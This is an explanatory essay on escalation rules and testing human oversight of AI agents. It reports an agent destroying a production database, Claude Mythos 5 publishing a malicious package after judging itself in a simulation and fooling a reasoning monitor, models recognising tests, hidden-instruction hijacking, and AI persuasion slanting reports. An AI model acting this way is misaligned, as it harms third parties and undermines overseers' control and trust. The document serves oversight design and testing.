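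The overseer should see the facts before the agent's recommendation, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A second model could add the best argument for refusing, though it may miss the same problems as the agent.

An agent that wants approval can also slant a report without stating anything false. Albert's second presentation drew on horror films its programmers had seen, and a text message from Albert could do the same in fewer words. In *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, the first-person version of the message ends with "Please send help", which puts pressure on the programmers. The original version, which a mechanism would send about Albert, contains no such request.

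*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this kind of pressure can be. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations, mostly about British policy. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

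The advantage seems to come from how much the AI writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This supports a strict word limit on the agent's part of a report. It also suggests that an overseer with doubts should check the records or call a colleague before starting a long conversation with the agent.

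A word limit is only a partial defence, since even with one the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiments may exaggerate the danger for a report about a database, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade people, and because an engineer can check what a storage volume holds more easily than a voter can check the effects of a policy.

### Stop, carry on or act after a deadline

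While it waits, an agent can stop completely, continue with steps that somebody can easily undo, or wait until a deadline and then act.

Stopping is the safest choice for most deletions, but a trial at the University of Pennsylvania showed that it can do harm. Doctors there sometimes prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Penn Medicine reports that researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either an almost unavoidable block on the second drug or the hospital's usual pharmacist intervention. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts with the block, compared with 13.5% without it. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients who needed one of the drugs got it late. The group with the block had 194 alerts, so about one in 50 led to a harmful delay.

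Albert's case shows that both refusing and going ahead by default can lead to bad outcomes. Suppose Albert has honestly reported that it wants to improve itself faster, but the oversight committee won't meet until after Bertram would have overtaken Albert. The table gives the expected utility of each default, using the earlier figures for Albert's chances. A good future is worth 100 points, and there is no penalty because nobody is deceiving anyone.

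| | Bertram is a real threat | Bertram is a short trial run |
|---|---|---|
| No answer means no | 40 | 95 |
| No answer means yes | 90 | 70 |
| The committee answers correctly in time | 90 | 95 |

Refusing by default loses 50 points if the threat is real, and going ahead by default loses 25 if it isn't, so going ahead is better on average if the chance of a real threat is above one in three. At one in three, both defaults are worth about 77 points, while a correct answer in time is worth about 93. The programmers would gain more from a faster committee than from the right choice of default. For example, they could let two members approve a few days of faster improvement by phone.

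The calculation depends on Albert's own estimate of the chance that Bertram is a real threat. If silence counts as approval, an agent seeking approval also has a reason to send its report when everyone is asleep. The people responsible for a system should therefore decide in advance, for each type of action, what happens by default if no one responds. An unanswered report should pass to a second person before any deadline.

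In the PocketOS case, waiting would have left a login error in place for a few more hours, while acting destroyed the database, so the agent clearly should not act if the overseer doesn't reply. A security agent that finds a laptop sending customer records to a stranger should disconnect it without waiting for a reply and report at once, because waiting could be disastrous and anyone can reconnect the laptop later. If wrongly acting and wrongly waiting would both cause severe and permanent harm, as in Albert's case, neither default is good enough and somebody has to be on call.

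An agent loses less time waiting if it continues with reversible steps. The PocketOS agent could have built a new test environment while its question was open. But an agent shouldn't take steps that make it awkward for the overseer to refuse, such as telling customers that the system will be down tonight. It also has to pause at a point where stopping is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving data between two databases may leave both unusable, so the gate should pause it for approval before the move begins.

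### Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave each member of their group a software agent called Friday and ran into the problem of unanswered questions. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves, which rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. "Adjustable autonomy" means that an agent can hand decisions to a person and take them back.

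The first version learned from its users' past choices when to ask them. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user would come. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This led to new failures:

- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division's director.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out.
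- One user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The time limit returned the decision to an agent that had asked for help because it couldn't decide well. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with strategies that could pass control back and forth several times. They wrote H for asking the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements to buy time, for example by delaying the meeting. In the failed version, H(5)A, the agent asked, waited five minutes and then acted. In a longer strategy, HDHA, the agent asks, delays the meeting, asks again and only then acts.

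To compare strategies, they took the expected quality of the decision at each moment the user might answer, subtracted the harm caused by waiting until then, and averaged the results, weighted by how likely the user was to answer at each moment. Delaying the meeting caused some harm itself but reduced the harm from further waiting.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth −5, because it might cancel something important. The user has a 40% chance of answering in the first five minutes. A delay costs 2 points and gives a user who hasn't answered a 70% chance of doing so. Leaving out the other costs of waiting:

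- H(5)A is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1.
- HDHA is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5)) = 6.1.

If Friday's decision were worth 8 points instead of −5, H(5)A would be worth 8.8 and HDHA about 8.4, so the delay would no longer be worthwhile. Delaying helps most when the agent would decide badly on its own, which is also when an escalation rule matters most.

The new version planned several steps ahead and could never delay the same meeting four times. Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious failures, though they still made small mistakes. Some users started arriving early for meetings in case Friday decided they were late.

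Users could also forbid Friday from acting alone in some situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. Friday otherwise chose when to ask, but in these situations it had to, even if it calculated that acting alone was better. This was an early example of a mandatory escalation rule set by the overseer. However, the stakes were low, and the planning model assumed that a user who answered was always right. Anthropic's testers show that this assumption can be unsafe.

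### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a provision on human oversight, Article 14, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain safety components of products and systems for listed uses such as education and the administration of justice. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

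- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, originally 2 August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

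Article 14 gives people the ability to watch and intervene, but it doesn't require the system to report any particular decision. A provider could comply with a good display and a stop button, and the overseer would still have to be looking at the right moment. Under a mandatory reporting rule, the action itself triggers a report to the overseer, even if no one is watching. A provider could include such a rule among its oversight measures, since Article 14 leaves the choice of measures fairly open.

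Its closest equivalent to a hold is a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents poorly. Many agents, probably including a coding agent at a small software company, don't count as high-risk. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic stop button, but an agent in a new situation may do something nobody foresaw. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

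Gardhouse and colleagues also found a gap between the duties of companies that build high-risk systems and those of companies that use them. Under the Act, the builder has to design oversight measures and explain them. The user has to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, but the Act doesn't clearly require the user to put the builder's measures into practice. A builder could therefore supply a gate that reports every irreversible action, and the user might be free to leave it unconnected.

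## Testing whether the rule holds

A lack of reports can mean either that the rule is broken or that the agent has done nothing dangerous. To find out which, a company has to send a dangerous action to the gate and see whether the gate escalates it.

### Five tests in order

An escalation goes through several stages, any of which can fail while the others work. Testing them in order shows which one needs fixing.

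| Test | What the tester does | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Submits known dangerous actions, each with a harmless twin | The rule escalates the dangerous action and ignores the twin | A dangerous action scores low or never reaches the trigger |
| Report | Sends a report by the usual route, by day and at night | The person on duty can soon name the action and the system at risk | The report goes to an old mailbox, or its reader can't tell what is at stake |
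| Hold | Has an agent try to delete a disposable database, and leaves the request unanswered | The database is intact after the deadline | The deletion goes ahead |
| Overseer | Mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones | The overseer refuses only the dangerous ones | The overseer approves a dangerous request, or refuses everything |
| Change | Repeats the other tests after an update, or when another agent or overseer takes over | Every case that passed before still passes | An action that the rule used to catch gets through |

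The harmless twins matter because a rule that escalates everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous actions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends reporting both of a gate's error rates for this reason. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), which tests permission controls on groups of agents, gives each pair a single score, C = (1 − D) × A, where D is 1 if the forbidden action goes through and A is 1 if the permitted action does. C is 1 only if the control blocks the forbidden action and allows the permitted one.

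A gate that blocks everything in half the scenarios and allows everything in the other half scores zero on pairs, because it never distinguishes the forbidden action from the permitted one in the same scenario. It still stops 50% of the forbidden actions and allows 50% of the permitted ones, so those rates alone would make it look mediocre. For PocketOS, a suitable pair would be a request to delete the volume with the live database and a request to delete an empty test volume.

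In the hold test, the tester should check the database directly rather than rely on the agent's account. The tester should also do one run with nobody available to answer, since some gates behave differently when an agent works unattended.

A company also needs to test the whole chain, because a failure at any step can let a dangerous action through. Suppose the trigger catches 83% of dangerous actions, 99% of reports arrive, the hold works 99% of the time, and the overseer refuses 90% of the dangerous requests. The rule then stops about 73% of dangerous actions. If the overseer refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous requests, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, the rule stops about 11%.

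### How much a test can prove

Claude Code's classifier missed about nine of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's set, a rate of 17%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Nine or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 9%, and nine or fewer would occur only about 3% of the time if it were 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 dangerous actions to narrow the interval to three percentage points on either side.

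A trigger with a perfect test score can still miss cases. The 3/N limit for an agent's record also applies to a trigger, so if it misses none of 300 independent cases, its true miss rate could still be up to about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), twenty repeated runs could show only that a model changed its verdict less than about 16% of the time.

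These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outsiders tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic explains that these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. If every run of a scenario were bound to end the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The actual limit is somewhere between these two figures.

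*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails respect a user's permissions by placing each operation in four contexts. Its 160 test inputs come from 40 scenarios, and the paper warns against counting the inputs as independent scenarios.

### Where the dangerous cases come from

Real cases are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice, record and label it. If 20 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, as in the earlier example, collecting 600 cases means examining about 300,000 actions. Anthropic drew its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

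Developers can write as many synthetic cases as they want. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send confidential data outside a company, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them, a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the synthetic attempts involved a different kind of danger. But in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had to judge whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent. A synthetic case with a short, tidy conversation doesn't test that judgment.

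The wording of a synthetic case can also hide a failure. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did something the user hadn't authorised. Claude Code never did so when the prompt stated what the user consented to, but the rate was 17.1% on the same scenarios without that statement. Real users seldom list everything that is off-limits, so a test that does will make an agent look safer than it is.

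### Two measurements of the same gate

An independent test of Claude Code's classifier produced a far worse result than Anthropic's own test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how precisely they named their target, how many things they could affect, and whether they concerned a test or production system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in sealed environments and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and the permission gate let 115 of the unsafe actions through.

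| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 52, from employees' real sessions | 142, from 128 invented requests |
| What made an action dangerous | Someone refused or flagged it | It affected something outside a fixed list for that request |
| Share missed | 17% | 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%) |
| Share of safe actions blocked | 0.4% | 20% |

Sampling explains much of the gap. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with almost the same name. Such cases make up only part of ordinary work. Ji and colleagues stress that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

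The labels also differ, since cancelling the colleague's job is always unsafe under the fixed lists, even if the colleague no longer needs it. In a real session, the user might not notice or object, and the action would then never enter Anthropic's set. Claude Opus used the lists to label each action, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

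The remaining difference is coverage. Auto mode allows a category of actions automatically, without sending them to its classifier. That category included 93 of the 253 actions, and all 51 unsafe ones among them counted as misses. The classifier examined the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones, or 70%. Coverage therefore accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results, and sampling and labelling account for most of the rest. A company that tested only the classifier would overlook those 11 points, so the trigger test has to start from all the agent's actions, including those the classifier didn't examine.

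The miss rate a company should expect depends on the mix of dangerous actions its own agent takes, so neither figure applies directly. If a tenth of those actions resembled the ones in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the gate would miss about 23% of them. The stress test covers one model and the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

Ji and colleagues also found that the gate was stricter in production systems, where it blocked 35% of safe actions, compared with 9% in test systems. It still missed 75% of the unsafe ones. They suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them. That would turn this part of the gate into an escalation rule, so a false alarm would lead to a question for the user.

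### Testing again after a change

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, to attack the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

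On this held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure may overstate the classifier's performance, because Anthropic used the shared attacks to make the improvements. The held-out result is better evidence that the improvements will carry over to new attacks. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

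The new version also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one caught. It catches more attacks overall, but a company is less safe if its worst danger is among the 18. A tester should therefore keep every case the rule has passed and recheck each one after an update, instead of comparing only the averages.

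Switching to another agent calls for the same tests, even if the underlying model doesn't change. *SNARE* (2026) ran 10,000 trials with four agent programs and five models, and about a fifth of the harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. The agent program accounted for 56.1% of the variation in this rate, and particular combinations of program and model for another 23.1%. Testers shouldn't pool results from several agents either. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, and a drop in the overall pass rate came entirely from one of them.

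To test hand-overs between agents, a tester can have the main agent pass on an instruction the user never gave. The system passes if it escalates the instruction to a human overseer at the hand-over or holds the resulting action.

### Whether Albert should treat a test as real

In *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, Reay asked whether Albert should consider that the news about Bertram might be a test, or whether his programmers should forbid him to do so in order to get honest results. One participant answered that Albert has to handle a test exactly as if it were real, and added, "And that should itself be tested." The participant saw Albert as similar to a self-driving car, which has a potentially lethal bug if it behaves differently on a simulated road.

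The arithmetic supports this answer for reports. Suppose Albert is 99% sure that the news is a test. A needless report loses 0.1 points by wasting his programmers' time, while staying silent about a real threat loses 40 points. Silence therefore loses 0.4 points on average, about four times as much as reporting.

Several Claude models have made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. It had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then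 concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic at first thought the models had honestly mistaken real systems for simulated ones, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk but mostly behaved the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

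An action shouldn't be exempt from escalation because the agent, or a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, believes it is part of a test. Anthropic found that one such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. The auto mode classifier, which doesn't see the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic checked.

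The incidents also show how a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Before a rehearsal, the tester should confirm that the agent can't reach any real system, rather than just telling the agent that it can't.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

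This measures what models can do when someone asks them directly, so it is closer to an upper limit on what they notice by themselves. Still, models do notice tests without being asked. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also knew in cases where it made no remark (model report, quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for the same reason. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and that the model did not always put it into words.

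Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour as separate questions. There is some evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, in *Evaluation Awareness*, researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, though its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little.

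Rehearsed emergencies can make an escalation rule look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of rehearsals and always reports in them, but reports only half the time when it thinks the situation is real. It will report in 90% of rehearsals and 50% of real emergencies. Running more rehearsals of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the 90% figure without revealing the lower rate in real emergencies.

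Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results together with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A tester can also compare how the agent behaves in rehearsals it seems to recognise with how it behaves in the others, though the agent will recognise some without showing it. Rehearsals are much better at testing the parts of the rule that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as whether the gate holds a deletion and whether the right person's phone rings. Those results are valid even if the agent suspected a rehearsal.

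### Checks to keep running

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour as serious as the Mythos 5 incident, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

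A company can test overseers during ordinary work by planting reports of dangerous requests that do nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's trial. One planted report a month is too few to judge a single overseer, who could catch all twelve in a year even with a long-run miss rate of about 22%. Combining results from several overseers gives a better estimate. Planted reports also create Albert's problem for people. If most serious reports are planted, an overseer may assume that the real one is too, so the company should reveal that a report was planted only after the overseer has decided.

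Missed escalations produce no report, so auditors have to look for them. In the earlier example, the two-stage classifier missed about three dangerous actions in 10,000. A random audit of 300 actions would have only a 9% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every irreversible action that was not escalated is more efficient, since an average agent takes only about 80 of these in 10,000 actions. The rest of the audit can focus on actions that scored just below the threshold, with a small random sample in case the score is wrong.

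An audit can also miss cases. Anthropic found three of its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in July 2026, months after the earliest had happened. The two affected companies it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a group of sessions with internet access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first pass flagged. The search found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents, but it found all four again, which gave some assurance that the method worked. A company can get similar assurance by hiding a few known dangerous actions among the records it gives its auditors.
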